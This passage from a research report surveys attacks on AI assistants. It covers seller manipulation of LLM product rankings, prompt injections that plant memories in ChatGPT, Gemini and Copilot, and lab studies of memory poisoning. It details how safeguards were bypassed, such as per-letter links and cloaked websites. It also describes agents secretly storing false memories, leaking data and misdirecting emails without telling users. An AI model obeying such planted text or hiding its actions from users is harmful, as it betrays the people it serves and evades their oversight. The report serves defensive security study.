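The policy covers only Google Search, so Google can't use it to clean up ChatGPT's answers, and it doesn't mention the separate Gemini app. Nobody appears to have published a test comparing AI Overviews before and after the change. The closest later evidence is a November study of shopping scams, reported by Landymore (2026) in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*. The company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Shops that impersonated real retailers, revived defunct ones or sold knockoffs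 appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a shop, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it.

The study doesn't show that the scammers were targeting AI, and it has no earlier figure for comparison. But smaller brands were the most likely to lose out to fake shops, as one would expect if scammers can more easily control an assistant's answer when little information is available.

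### Reordering a shortlist of products

An AI shopping service often finds a handful of products and then uses a language model to rank them. The model reads the sellers' descriptions, so a seller can try to get its product ranked first by changing the text of its listing.

*E-GEO* (2025) sets up this contest with ten product listings at a time. One model rewrites a listing, and another ranks all ten before and after the change. The rankers are Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each ranker must also flag any products whose descriptions look misleading or manipulative, which tests whether the model a seller is trying to persuade can also detect the manipulation.

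Across the 1,152 attacks in *SCI-Defense* (2026), the seller's product ranked in the top three 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the attack. In one case, an argument for a garden hose, placed inside its product description, moved it from tenth place to first.

*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 such methods on 729 products and documents, using four ranking models. The weakest methods used a model's internal weights to compute a string of text to add to the listing. Rewriting the whole description to be more persuasive worked better, even without querying the ranking model. The best results came from querying the ranking model repeatedly and keeping the changes that raised the product's position. An ordinary seller can do this with any shopping assistant that answers enough questions, and an adaptive attacker would work the same way.

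Defenders could have a model rewrite every description in neutral language before the ranking. *SCI-Defense* finds that this weakens the attack, but it also alters every honest listing and doesn't tell the platform which seller to penalise. Defenders can also use a second model to look for manipulation. In tests by Nimase and colleagues, such a model could distinguish all the effective methods from clean text. But once they set it to raise few false alarms, the query-based attacks and several of the rewriting attacks kept most of their gains. A keyword filter caught a different set of methods, so combining the two might help.

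Even a low rate of false alarms can harm many honest sellers, because honest listings far outnumber manipulated ones. If a marketplace had a million honest listings, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 50,000 of them. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would reduce that to 1,000, but the detector would then miss more manipulation. Manipulation is also hard to define in principle, because a persuasive description may be accurate and shops have always let sellers praise their goods.

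These experiments begin with the product already on the shortlist, which makes the seller's task easier than on the open web. When Liu and colleagues published articles about a fictitious product, only three of the ten services (Doubao, Wenxin and Qwen, all Chinese) cited them within a week. Even on those three, under 5% of later answers repeated a distinctive claim from the articles. A seller on a large marketplace is in a much stronger position, because the marketplace itself supplies the listing to the model.

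### What carries over from search spam

Search companies have spent more than two decades fighting attempts to push bad pages up the rankings, and some of that work also protects AI answers. A page that a search system never finds can't influence the answer, which is why the pages that Guerra and colleagues didn't submit failed every time. In a separate test on ChatGPT, they found that pages stuffed with keywords had about a third of the usual odds of being retrieved, although that estimate is very uncertain.

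Each assistant needs its own version of these defences. *What Drives AI Citations?* found that every page ChatGPT cited came from its own searches, which ordered results differently from Google and Bing. A site that Google has demoted may therefore still do well in ChatGPT. Search experts told Germain that some tricks that now work on AI tools would no longer fool an ordinary search engine.

Judging a page by its site's reputation also works less well when strangers can publish there. Liu and colleagues found that, on average, about eight of each assistant's ten most-cited sites let ordinary users post. A spammer who loses one account can open another, and a search company can hardly remove all of Reddit or YouTube from its results.

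Links are also a less useful warning sign than they were. Spammers used to need links from other sites to raise a page's rank, and search engines could trace those links. To influence an AI answer, spammers may only need several pages that praise the same product in plain text.

The bigger change is in what the user sees. Search results list competing sites by name, so a reader can notice that a claim comes from the company itself, or that the only results are blogs and fringe forums. An AI answer merges the sources into one text. As Ray put it, "Before, Google would give you 10 blue links", whereas AI gives just one answer. That answer may include links, but they help only readers who open them.

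A chatbot's single answer can also be better than a list of links, because the chatbot can compare its sources and tell the user that a claim is false. In the propaganda test, NPR found that chatbots exposed users to unchallenged falsehoods less often than ordinary search results did, although AI summaries did so more often.

In a data void, the assistant may have no other sources to compare, but it could at least say that it found only one. Guerra and colleagues saw more warnings when the question expressed doubt. ChatGPT flagged the planted page in 7 of 13 answers to sceptical questions and 3 of 14 answers to neutral ones, while Gemini flagged it in 5 of 17 and 1 of 18. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the models can often recognise weak evidence but rarely mention it unless the user sounds sceptical. Companies could train them to mention it every time.

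## ChatGPT's memory: flaws repaired and reopened, 2024 to 2026

Outsiders can also get a false claim into an assistant's memory. Security researchers have planted memories in ChatGPT many times since OpenAI introduced memory in 2024. They usually publish the dates when they reported a flaw and when OpenAI fixed it, which show how long repairs take and how soon somebody gets around them. Most of them used the planted memory to steal data rather than to change a recommendation, and OpenAI's repairs have mostly dealt with the theft.

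### The first planted memories

In May 2024, Rehberger told OpenAI that outside content could write to ChatGPT's memory. He described the attack in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, the first of several posts about it on his blog. ChatGPT followed instructions in an uploaded image or in a Google Doc that the user had mentioned in a chat. It saved invented facts about the user, which it then used in new conversations. Rehberger could add dozens of false memories at once or delete all the real ones. The main sign of these changes was a "Memory updated" notice at the top of the answer.

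Web pages were harder to use than documents or images. ChatGPT read Rehberger's page but at first wouldn't save anything from it. He got past this by having the page ask for a picture and a memory together, and had some success with a page that asked ChatGPT to save the memory after a later message from the user. The protection was therefore probably a model's judgment about which text looked suspicious, and not, as he had first suspected, a firm rule that disabled the memory tool whenever outside text was in the conversation. Documents and images didn't seem to have even the weaker protection.

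Rehberger later planted a false memory in ChatGPT that the user wanted every question answered with a maintenance notice, as he explains in Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*. ChatGPT then refused every request, in all conversations, until the user found the entry and deleted it. An attacker could plant a false preference for a brand in the same way.

In June 2024, he sent OpenAI a more serious version, which he called SpAIware. A web page stored an instruction in ChatGPT's memory, and from then on the ChatGPT app for Mac sent the attacker everything the user typed and ChatGPT replied. The app did this by loading an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the conversation's text in the image's address. OpenAI fixed the flaw in September 2024, in version 1.2024.247 of the app.

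That fix blocked the images, but according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a website or document could still store any memory its author wanted.

Rehberger had already reported the image trick in April 2023. That December, OpenAI introduced url_safe, which checks whether an address is safe before ChatGPT displays a link or image. At first, it protected only the web version. The iPhone app stayed vulnerable, and OpenAI released its Mac and Android apps in 2024 with the same flaw. OpenAI fixed the Mac app about 17 months after Rehberger's original report.

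### Safety issue or security flaw

OpenAI closed Rehberger's May 2024 report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Broadly, a security vulnerability lets an outsider read, change or disrupt something the system should protect. A model safety issue concerns what the model says or does, such as giving dangerous advice.

Rehberger objected that planted memories damage the integrity of the user's profile and every later conversation. In security, data has integrity if nobody has changed it without permission. By that definition he has the better argument, because a stranger's document had added entries to the user's stored data and could erase the rest.

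OpenAI didn't explain its decision to him, but there is a plausible case for it. Nobody had broken into an account, and the memory tool had worked as designed. The fault was the model's tendency to follow instructions in the document, which engineers can't remove with an ordinary patch.

The decision seems to have affected the repair. OpenAI closed the report about false memories, but within about three months it fixed SpAIware, in which Rehberger combined the same weakness with data theft. Two reports are too few to prove that the label set the priority, but the repair covered only the part that OpenAI already recognised as a security problem.

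Blocking data leaks doesn't protect users from recommendation poisoning. An attacker who wants ChatGPT to favour a hotel chain only has to bias its answers and doesn't need to extract any data.

In March, OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Bug Bounty for reports like Rehberger's, covering risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. Its safety and security teams can pass reports to each other, so a report submitted under the wrong category is less likely to be dismissed. The programme accepts reports of prompt injections that make an agent leak sensitive information or take a harmful action, if the attack works at least half the time.

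It isn't clear whether a planted preference for a hotel chain would count as a harmful action. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. The 50% threshold would also exclude attacks like Rehberger's first attempts through web pages, which worked only a few times. The threshold filters out results that nobody can reproduce, but an attacker who reaches thousands of people can succeed with a much lower rate.

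In March 2026, Rehberger reported an attack on Claude's memory, and Anthropic similarly closed the ticket as a safety issue. He says in Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* that Anthropic encouraged him to send the research to a separate address for model flaws, and that he did so but never got a response.

### Tenable's route through blog comments

Tenable examined ChatGPT in late 2024 and found that the chatbot passed web pages to a separate model, SearchGPT, which had no access to the user's memories. This looks like an attempt to contain prompt injection, because a malicious page could manipulate SearchGPT without reaching anything private.

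ChatGPT was vulnerable because it read SearchGPT's replies as part of its own conversation. Tenable put instructions in a blog comment and asked ChatGPT to summarise the post. SearchGPT followed the instructions and ended its summary with new ones, which ChatGPT then followed. A stranger's comment could therefore add to ChatGPT's memory of the user, even though SearchGPT had no access to that memory.

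According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* (2025), OpenAI repeatedly directed the researchers on 30 December 2024 to a bug-reporting platform that they said they couldn't use. An employee then confirmed that they already had the right address, and Tenable sent the full report that day. Tenable asked for an update six times, the last on 16 March 2025, and published the advisory without a fix.

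Tenable had reported a way around OpenAI's url_safe check on 10 December 2024, and this flaw was also unresolved when Tenable published its findings. The check always approved addresses at bing.com, and Bing's search results use bing.com links that redirect to other sites. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) explains that an attacker only had to get a site listed in Bing to obtain a link that the check would approve.

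In November 2025, Tenable published seven weaknesses and techniques that attackers could combine. They included the comments, misleading replies, memory writes and Bing links, as well as the automatically submitted prompts, which OpenAI had taken 87 days to fix. Another was a display bug that hid part of ChatGPT's answer, so the user wouldn't see the instructions passing from one model to the other.

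A user could trigger the remaining weakness just by asking an innocent question. Tenable built several websites on niche subjects, including a humorous one about its own team, the "LLM Ninjas", and waited for OpenAI to index it. The site showed malicious instructions to SearchGPT and a normal page to everyone else. Asking ChatGPT about the team then triggered the attack. As with Germain's hot-dog article, the subject was so narrow that few other pages competed with it.

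According to Tenable's *HackedGPT*, the researchers worked with OpenAI to fix some of these problems, and several still affected GPT-5. The published demonstration of the memory attack used the older GPT-4o, so it doesn't show whether that attack also worked on GPT-5.

Another company, LayerX, found a way to write to ChatGPT's memory without persuading a model. Paz (2025), in *ChatGPT Tainted Memories*, reported that a malicious web page could make the user's browser send ChatGPT a forged request to store a memory. The request worked because the user was already logged in. LayerX told OpenAI about the flaw but withheld the technical details, and no repair date has been found.

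### ZombieAgent and its 81 days

The security company Radware found the ZombieAgent attack by getting around the fix for an earlier one, ShadowLeak. ShadowLeak began with an email containing hidden instructions, such as white text on a white background. When ChatGPT's Deep Research agent read the instructions in the user's inbox, it followed them, adding private information to the end of the attacker's web address and opening the link. The attacker could then read the information in their server's logs.

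OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open links only exactly as it had received them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. ThreatCluster's *OpenAI Addresses Multiple Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities in ChatGPT*, which summarises an article in The Register, dates the ShadowLeak repair to 3 September 2025.

Zvika Babo of Radware got past the ban on editing links by giving ChatGPT a separate, finished link for each letter and digit. To send the name "Doe", ChatGPT would open the links for d, o and e in turn. The attacker could learn just as much from which links ChatGPT opened as from an edited link.

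OpenAI had also tried to separate memory from connected services. Once ChatGPT had used a service such as Gmail, it couldn't use memory in the same chat, and it couldn't open an attacker's links from memory. But Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then Gmail.

Babo used a file that the victim would share with ChatGPT. Instructions in the file made ChatGPT store two rules in its memory. The first made it look for an email with a certain subject before every answer and follow the email's instructions. The second made it save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The links were in the email, so the ban on opening links from memory didn't apply. An attacker could presumably change the email's instructions later by sending a new one.

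Radware also changed a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful medical advice. Of the ChatGPT demonstrations, this one came closest to steering a recommendation, and it didn't depend on links. But Radware describes it in only one sentence and doesn't quote the advice.

Babo reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days later. Bugcrowd, which receives such reports for OpenAI, asked for more detail within two hours. By 30 September it had reproduced the attack and forwarded the report to OpenAI. OpenAI had the report for the remaining 77 days. Bugcrowd contacted the company again on 28 October, after Radware asked about progress.

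If the ShadowLeak date is right, Radware reported a working successor 23 days after that fix. OpenAI therefore had a report of an unfixed flaw that allowed this kind of theft for 81 of the 104 days (78%) between the two fixes. These figures cover only one cycle of fix and new attack, and Babo may have found the new method before he reported it.

TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* pointed out that Radware didn't say how OpenAI had fixed the problem. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a 2026 post mainly about Microsoft's Copilot, Rehberger writes that ChatGPT and Gemini now use a search index to limit the addresses they automatically open or display to public ones. It isn't certain that OpenAI introduced this rule in response to ZombieAgent, but the rule would block links to pages missing from the index.

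An attacker could try to get one page indexed for each letter. Tenable had already done this with Bing and published the method in November 2025, while Babo's report was still open. Rehberger accepts that the index rule isn't a complete fix but thinks it limits large-scale theft.

### Gemini and Copilot had similar trouble

Google designed Gemini not to use sensitive tools, apparently including memory, while processing outside material. Rehberger got around this with a document that made Gemini end its summary with an instruction to save certain facts if the user replied "yes". Gemini then asked whether the user wanted to learn more. When the user said yes, Gemini treated the reply as permission and stored that the user was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

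He reported this in December 2024. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, according to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. In a statement to Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*, Google argued that an attacker would first have to trick the user into summarising a malicious document. That makes an attack on any one user less likely, although summarising documents from other people is one of Gemini's main uses.

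Google later blocked the delayed instruction. When a researcher at the security company SafeBreach tried it in 2025, Gemini refused every time. After experimenting, he concluded that Google's check compared the user's last message with Gemini's last output to see whether a "yes" made sense as permission.

The researcher then sent the victim a message that made Gemini ask two questions, one in Chinese requesting permission to do what the attacker wanted and a harmless one in English. An English speaker who said "yes" to the harmless question also satisfied the check. The researcher could also hide the Chinese question in a link, which Gemini's voice assistant didn't read aloud. In the demonstration, Gemini permanently stored a false name for the user.

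According to *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), SafeBreach reported its attack scenarios on 17 August 2025 and Google confirmed a fix on 14 November, 89 days later. Google had improved a classifier, a model that screens content for attacks. This stopped those scenarios, but it doesn't show that Gemini can now tell who has really given permission.

Unlike OpenAI, Microsoft fixed its chatbot's memory flaws before it closed the route for leaking data. Starting in October 2025, Rehberger reported that documents could add and delete memories in both the business and consumer versions of Copilot, and that the business version could leak data through a web preview. Microsoft reported the memory flaws fixed in December 2025, but didn't close the leak until 5 March 2026, 140 days after he reported it. Rehberger thinks Microsoft probably fixed the memory flaws by training the model further and blocking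 more suspicious content.

That same December, the security company Varonis told Microsoft that a web page could write to the memory of the consumer version of Copilot when Copilot summarised the page. Microsoft patched this about eight months later, on 18 August 2026. Rehberger had used uploaded files, so the December repair seems to have missed web pages, unless Varonis tested Copilot shortly before that repair. In one example in Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the researchers made Copilot describe a known software flaw as posing no risk. A company that relied on such advice might leave the flaw unpatched.

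Microsoft classed CoSnitch as a security vulnerability and scored it 8.8 out of 10. Its advisory credits three finders, one of them a Microsoft employee, so the flaw can't have been very hard to discover. The repair still took eight months, which suggests that the security label may keep a report open without making it urgent. OpenAI therefore wouldn't necessarily have fixed planted memories quickly even if it had accepted them as a security problem.

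### How much each repair closed

| Attack | Reported | Repaired | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: SpAIware | June 2024 | September 2024 | about 3 months |
| ChatGPT: memories through SearchGPT | 30 December 2024 | no fix by 16 March 2025 | over 76 days |
| ChatGPT: automatically submitted links | 15 April 2025 | 11 July 2025 | 87 days |
| Gemini: hidden questions | 17 August 2025 | 14 November 2025 | 89 days |
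| ChatGPT: ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 81 days |
| Copilot: leak through web preview | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 140 days |
| Copilot: CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | about 8 months |

Three of these repairs took between 81 and 89 days. Security researchers usually give a company 90 days before they publish, and Tenable planned to release its report on the automatic links 90 days after sending it. The companies may have been working to these deadlines, and if so, shorter ones might bring faster repairs. Three cases aren't enough to be confident about this.

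The narrowest repairs covered only one version of a product or one sequence of actions. OpenAI first protected ChatGPT's website but not its apps, and it stopped ChatGPT from using memory after Gmail but still let it use memory before Gmail. Attackers could get around such repairs with few new techniques.

The ban on altering links was broader, since it ended every attack in which ChatGPT itself wrote the stolen data into an address. The index rule is broader still, because it also blocks most ready-made links. But both rules concern data leaving ChatGPT, and researchers have kept finding other ways to get data out. In February 2026, OpenAI blocked one that used the system computers use to look up website addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt*. Later that year, OpenAI repaired Lockdown Mode, its optional restricted setting,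 according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*.

Google did something similar with Gemini. Techzine reports that Google restricted links to stop one form of data theft, then did nothing more about the underlying prompt injection because there was no other known way to get data out.

Companies can block a whole class of attack when the fault is in ordinary software. Web developers have standard defences against forged requests like the one LayerX found, and these don't depend on a model recognising an attack. A company can also remove the feature that the attacker needs. Researchers at Cisco poisoned the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so that it gave insecure advice in every project. Anthropic then removed the capability they had used from the system prompt.

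OpenAI has made it harder for documents and web pages to write memories in ChatGPT, and much harder for attackers to use those memories to send data out. But none of these reports describes a rule that stops outside text from ever becoming a stored memory, which recommendation poisoning would have to get past.

### What the published flaws leave out

These cases understate how often the defences work, because researchers rarely write reports about failed attacks and mostly mention them in passing. One of Rehberger's SpAIware pages stopped working in July 2024, before he found a replacement. The consumer version of Copilot consistently blocked his document when he retried an attack in 2026. The companies presumably stop many other attempts that outsiders never hear about.

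In another respect, the cases make the defences look better. Researchers often wait for a fix before they publish, so flaws that a company never fixes are less likely to appear, and criminals don't publish at all. Neither Varonis nor Microsoft knew of anyone exploiting CoSnitch, but such an attack would be hard to notice because, according to Varonis, writing the memory leaves no log entry for security tools to flag. Rehberger found that Microsoft's documentation, as of April 2026, said its audit logs didn't record memory changes in business Copilot.

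The published attacks also reflect what companies will pay researchers to report. A researcher who shows how to steal a user's emails has a clear case for a reward, but a report that ChatGPT can be made to recommend a certain mattress may be closed. This is probably one reason why many detailed accounts describe data theft through memory and few describe altered advice.

The ChatGPT memory attacks also predate the 2026 version of its memory. They mostly made ChatGPT save a note during a conversation, whereas the new system builds its memory in the background from past chats. This change might defeat instructions to save something immediately. But the new system might also pick up a false claim from an old chat in which ChatGPT had summarised a poisoned page, long after the user had forgotten it.

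## Laboratory tests of memory poisoning

A published flaw shows that an attack can work, but rarely shows how often it does. In a laboratory, researchers can repeat the same attack hundreds of times. They can also see whether an attack failed because the planted text was never stored, never retrieved, or retrieved and then ignored. Most of these tests use open-source memory systems, because outsiders can't look inside the ones that OpenAI and Anthropic run.

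### One poisoned result and the tasks that follow

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-source memory systems under the same attack. In each test, an agent works through a series of tasks in simulated versions of an office, a travel service, a bank or the workplace chat app Slack. Each task is a new session, so the agent knows about earlier tasks only through its memory. The 155 series have between 3 and 60 tasks each. Of these, 93 use a single setting, 31 mix all four, and 31 repeat the mixed series with a memory that already holds old conversations.

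In the first task, the researchers add the attacker's text to a single tool result, such as an email or file that a tool returns to the agent. The attacker can't change anything after that. In the banking tasks, the planted text tries to make the agent send $10 to a certain account. In the travel tasks, it tries to make the agent recommend the Riverside View Hotel, which is the simplest form of recommendation poisoning.

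The main agent runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Yang and colleagues measured how often the attack succeeded at three stages. Insertion success is the share of series in which memory contains at least part of the planted text's meaning after the first task. Retrieval success is the share of later tasks for which the memory system returns some of it. Later-task reach is the share of later tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

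Four of the five systems stored the planted text in about 98% of series or more, and Mem0 stored it in 61%. If the researchers had counted only storage, as some studies do, they would have concluded that the attack nearly always works.

A-MEM, which keeps a note on each session, retrieved the planted text in 89.84% of later tasks. When it did, the agent carried out the attacker's aim 23.39% of the time. The agent therefore did what the attacker wanted in about 21% of later tasks (0.8984 × 0.2339 ≈ 0.21).

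The researchers then improved the attack by giving another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacker's aim and a description of the memory system. The model rewrote the text over several rounds, tried each version on a separate set of simulated tasks, and received feedback on where it had failed. For A-MEM, retrieval rose only slightly, to 93.37%, but the agent now acted on the retrieved text 47.13% of the time. The attack therefore succeeded in about 44% of later tasks (0.9337 × 0.4713 ≈ 0.44).

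| Memory system | What it returns to the agent | Later tasks with planted text retrieved | Later tasks affected | Affected after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Notes on whole sessions | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | Facts about how people and things are related | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | A core memory it always shows, plus search results | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | Separate facts extracted from sessions | 57% | 8% | 21% |
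| Memora | Facts, plus the sessions they came from | 86% | 20% | 30% |

With A-MEM, the optimised text worked during the first task in 19% of series, compared with 25% for the earlier version, but its effect on later tasks doubled. A company that tested only the session in which the agent read the text would have thought the optimised version was weaker.

### Why Graphiti and Mem0 do better

Graphiti stores the full text of each session, including the attacker's, but its search returns only the relations it has extracted among people and things. An instruction to transfer money often doesn't fit this form as easily as a fact such as "Ana works for the Lisbon office". In one banking series that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the planted text word for word, but the facts it returned didn't include the instruction.

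Mem0 drops more at the start, when a model extracts facts from each session. In 39% of series, none of the planted text survived. When Mem0 did retrieve some of it, the agent acted on it only 14% of the time, compared with about 23% for the other four systems. The rewriting may have weakened the text, though the researchers don't test this.

Mem0's protection is weaker against a better attack. Optimising the attack raised Mem0's reach from 8% to 21%, as high as A-MEM's before optimisation, and Mem0 then stored the planted text in 77% of series. Graphiti's reach rose only from 8% to 9%. Mem0 probably did worse because it relies on a model to judge what is worth keeping, and an attacker can write text that the model will keep. Graphiti limits the form in which it returns memories, which is harder to get around with better wording.

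Neither system was designed to stop attacks, and the same features may make them less useful. When Yang and colleagues asked about old conversations after an attack, A-MEM answered 77% of the questions correctly and Memora 75%, compared with 70% for Graphiti, 65% for Letta and 64% for Mem0. The two systems with the highest scores also retrieved the planted text most often. Five systems are too few to establish a rule, but a system that returns whole sessions will also return whatever an attacker put in them.

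Memora can return planted text even when a search doesn't match it, because it links each fact to the session it came from and can return both. In one example, none of the 12 facts it found contained the attacker's text, but one of the seven linked sessions did.

The test compares complete systems, so it can't isolate the effect of any one design choice. The systems also return different amounts of material, but that doesn't seem to explain A-MEM's poor result, since A-MEM returned at most five notes, while Mem0 could return 20 facts.

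The model also matters. The researchers tested the text they had optimised on Luna with three other models. Graphiti had the lowest reach with all three, between 0.3% and 3%. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, Letta retrieved the planted text in every later task, but the agent acted on it in only 15% of them. A company could therefore reduce its exposure by changing the memory system or the model, even if it could not detect attacks.

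### How a planted memory makes copies of itself

After each task, the memory system stores a record of what the agent did. If the agent followed the planted text, the new record may also contain that text. The researchers compared the memory before and after the first task, so they could tell whether retrieved text came from the original entries or later ones.

With A-MEM and the optimised attack, later entries supplied at least some of the planted text in 63% of the tasks where the system retrieved any, and all of it in 13%. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching memories can make an instruction look like an established practice.

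This makes memory poisoning harder to clean up. Even if a user finds and deletes the original note, the agent could still have a record of recommending the same hotel last month, and it may take that as a reason to recommend the hotel again.

### A memory that is already full

In the tests so far, the agent started with an empty memory, so the planted text had little competition. Real users have often talked to their assistant for months. To imitate this, the researchers loaded about 50 harmless conversations, containing roughly 500 messages, before planting the text. The attack then reached 0% to 5.3% of later tasks.

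This result isn't comparable with the 44% for A-MEM, because the tests with old conversations used the mixed series, in which most tasks have nothing to do with the attacker's aim. In mixed series without the old conversations, reach was between 2.7% and 14.3%. When the old conversations were added, reach fell from 8.2% to 4.7% for A-MEM and from 8.4% to 5.3% for Memora.

For both systems, nearly all of the drop came from the planted text being retrieved less often, because a fuller memory crowded it out. A-MEM retrieved the planted text in 38% of later tasks instead of 70%, but the agent was about as likely as before to act on the text once it was retrieved.

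Letta changed the most, from 14.3% to zero. It shows the agent its core memory in every session, so a successful attack lasts a long time. In the shorter mixed tests, the attack's reach stayed at around 15% even more than 30 tasks later. The researchers suspect that the old conversations affected which new information Letta promoted to its core memory, so the planted text rarely got in.

Many users can be affected even when only 5.3% of tasks are. With Memora, 45% of the series had at least one affected task. A mixed series has about 21 tasks after the first, so 5.3% is about 1.1 affected tasks per series. Fewer than half the series were affected, so those that were averaged two or three affected tasks. The 45% figure would matter more to a hotel that wants one booking, because it needs to succeed only once.

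### MINJA and a retest with six memories

A smaller experiment had already suggested that existing memories make an attack harder. In 2025, Dong and colleagues introduced MINJA (Memory Injection Attack). They reported that it got its text into memory in over 95% of attempts and achieved its aim in over 70% on most of their datasets.

MINJA is an attack on agents whose users share one memory, such as a hospital system that learns from questions asked by all its staff. The attacker, an ordinary user, asks questions that contain a false claim, for example that one patient's records have moved to another patient's number. They then repeat the question with less and less of the claim spelled out. The agent stores its mistaken answers as examples. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent may follow those examples and look up the second patient instead.

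In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a health-record agent. When the agent started with an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. When the agent started with six correct memories, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rate fell to about 6% on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama.

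The agent retrieved only the three stored questions most similar to the new one, so even a few correct memories could push the false ones out. When the researchers let it retrieve ten, the attack's success rate rose again, to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. A developer might raise this limit to make the agent better informed and unknowingly make the attack more effective again.

A poisoned record competes for retrieval only with records similar to the question. A new patient with one or two entries may therefore be almost as exposed as an empty memory, even in a real hospital system with millions of records. The same thing happens in data voids on the web, where a search has few relevant results. Sunil and colleagues' argument that such a hospital system would be very hard to poison therefore doesn't quite follow.

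The retest was also small, with one pair of patients, one question and 50 wordings of the false claim, and it used models that were already old. But it shows that MINJA's headline figures depended heavily on the memory being almost empty, and the much larger tests in MemoryDojo support the same conclusion.

### From a shared account to one email

MINJA requires the attacker to be able to talk to the victim's agent several times. *InjecMEM* (2026) describes an attack that needs only one interaction to steer later answers to an output the attacker has chosen. Neither attack applies easily to a personal assistant that only its owner can use.

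*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes GhostWriter, an attack that requires less access. The attacker can only send the victim an email or a calendar invitation. In one example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The agent stores the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker.

They tested 16 such scenarios on five memory systems, including A-MEM, Mem0 and Letta, running each on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in turn. Each agent had first processed a simulated working week of emails and meetings, so its memory wasn't empty. The agents stored the planted text about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour about 60% of the time.

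The 98% figure isn't very surprising, because most of these agents store nearly everything they receive. ChatGPT and Claude are more selective, so the figure is weak evidence about them. The 60% figure is more informative, though the paper doesn't make clear whether it covers all attempts or only those in which the agent retrieved the planted memory.

Mem0 also did much worse here than in MemoryDojo, storing the planted text in most cases. This is probably because Torres and colleagues mainly used polite, factual messages. Mem0 is supposed to extract facts such as a colleague's new address, and a memory system that does this can store false ones even if it filters out commands.

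ExpeL was the system least vulnerable to poisoning, which succeeded between 28% and 63% of the time depending on the model. It stores accounts of past tasks as examples to learn from, and examples seem to influence the agent less than facts do. But ExpeL followed an ordinary prompt injection, which demands immediate action, 92% of the time, while most of the other systems almost never did. A product can therefore pass a standard injection test and still be easy to poison, or fail the test and be harder to poison.

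In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set a harder task for the attacker, who sends one email and never finds out what happened. The attack counts as a success only if the agent stores the false memory, doesn't mention it to the user and acts on it in a later session. The researchers call their set of test cases WhisperBench and their attack MemGhost.

To build MemGhost, the researchers made an imitation agent and trained a model to write emails that would fool it into storing a false memory. The model scored higher when the imitation agent stored the memory without mentioning it. The researchers then sent the finished emails to real agent software that the model hadn't trained on.

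When the agent checked the inbox on a schedule, without the user present, MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. On agents built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and running Claude Sonnet 4.6, it succeeded in 71.4%. When the user asked the agent to check the inbox, the rates were lower, at 75.0% on OpenClaw and 48.2% on the Claude Code agents.

Five simpler attacks, which used well-known ways of asking the agent to save something silently, never succeeded on either setup. Both setups would have looked safe if the researchers had tested only these fixed attacks. MemGhost's attacker is adaptive, although it adapts to an imitation of the agent and never sees the real agent's responses.

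MemGhost also relies on the user not asking what the agent did. When the request to check the inbox ended by asking the agent to report what it had checked and done, the full attack succeeded in only 1.8% of cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 23.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenClaw still stored the false memory 68% of the time, and the user found out but would have had to remove it.

The success rates need correcting for how the researchers chose the cases. They wrote 200 cases, put each false memory directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 in which it changed the agent's behaviour. They then tested MemGhost on 56 of these. This is a sensible way to test whether an email can plant a memory that is known to work, but it leaves out false memories that the agent would have ignored. If the attack had failed in all 92 excluded cases, a success rate of 87.5% across the 108 would be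 about 47% across the original 200.

### When the planted text is already in the file

Programming agents often keep their memory in plain text files that the user can read and edit. Many users copy such files from public collections, and anyone who can change a shared project may be able to change its memory file too. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of a poisoned memory file by putting malicious text directly into the memory files of Claude Code and of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and giving each agent an ordinary task.

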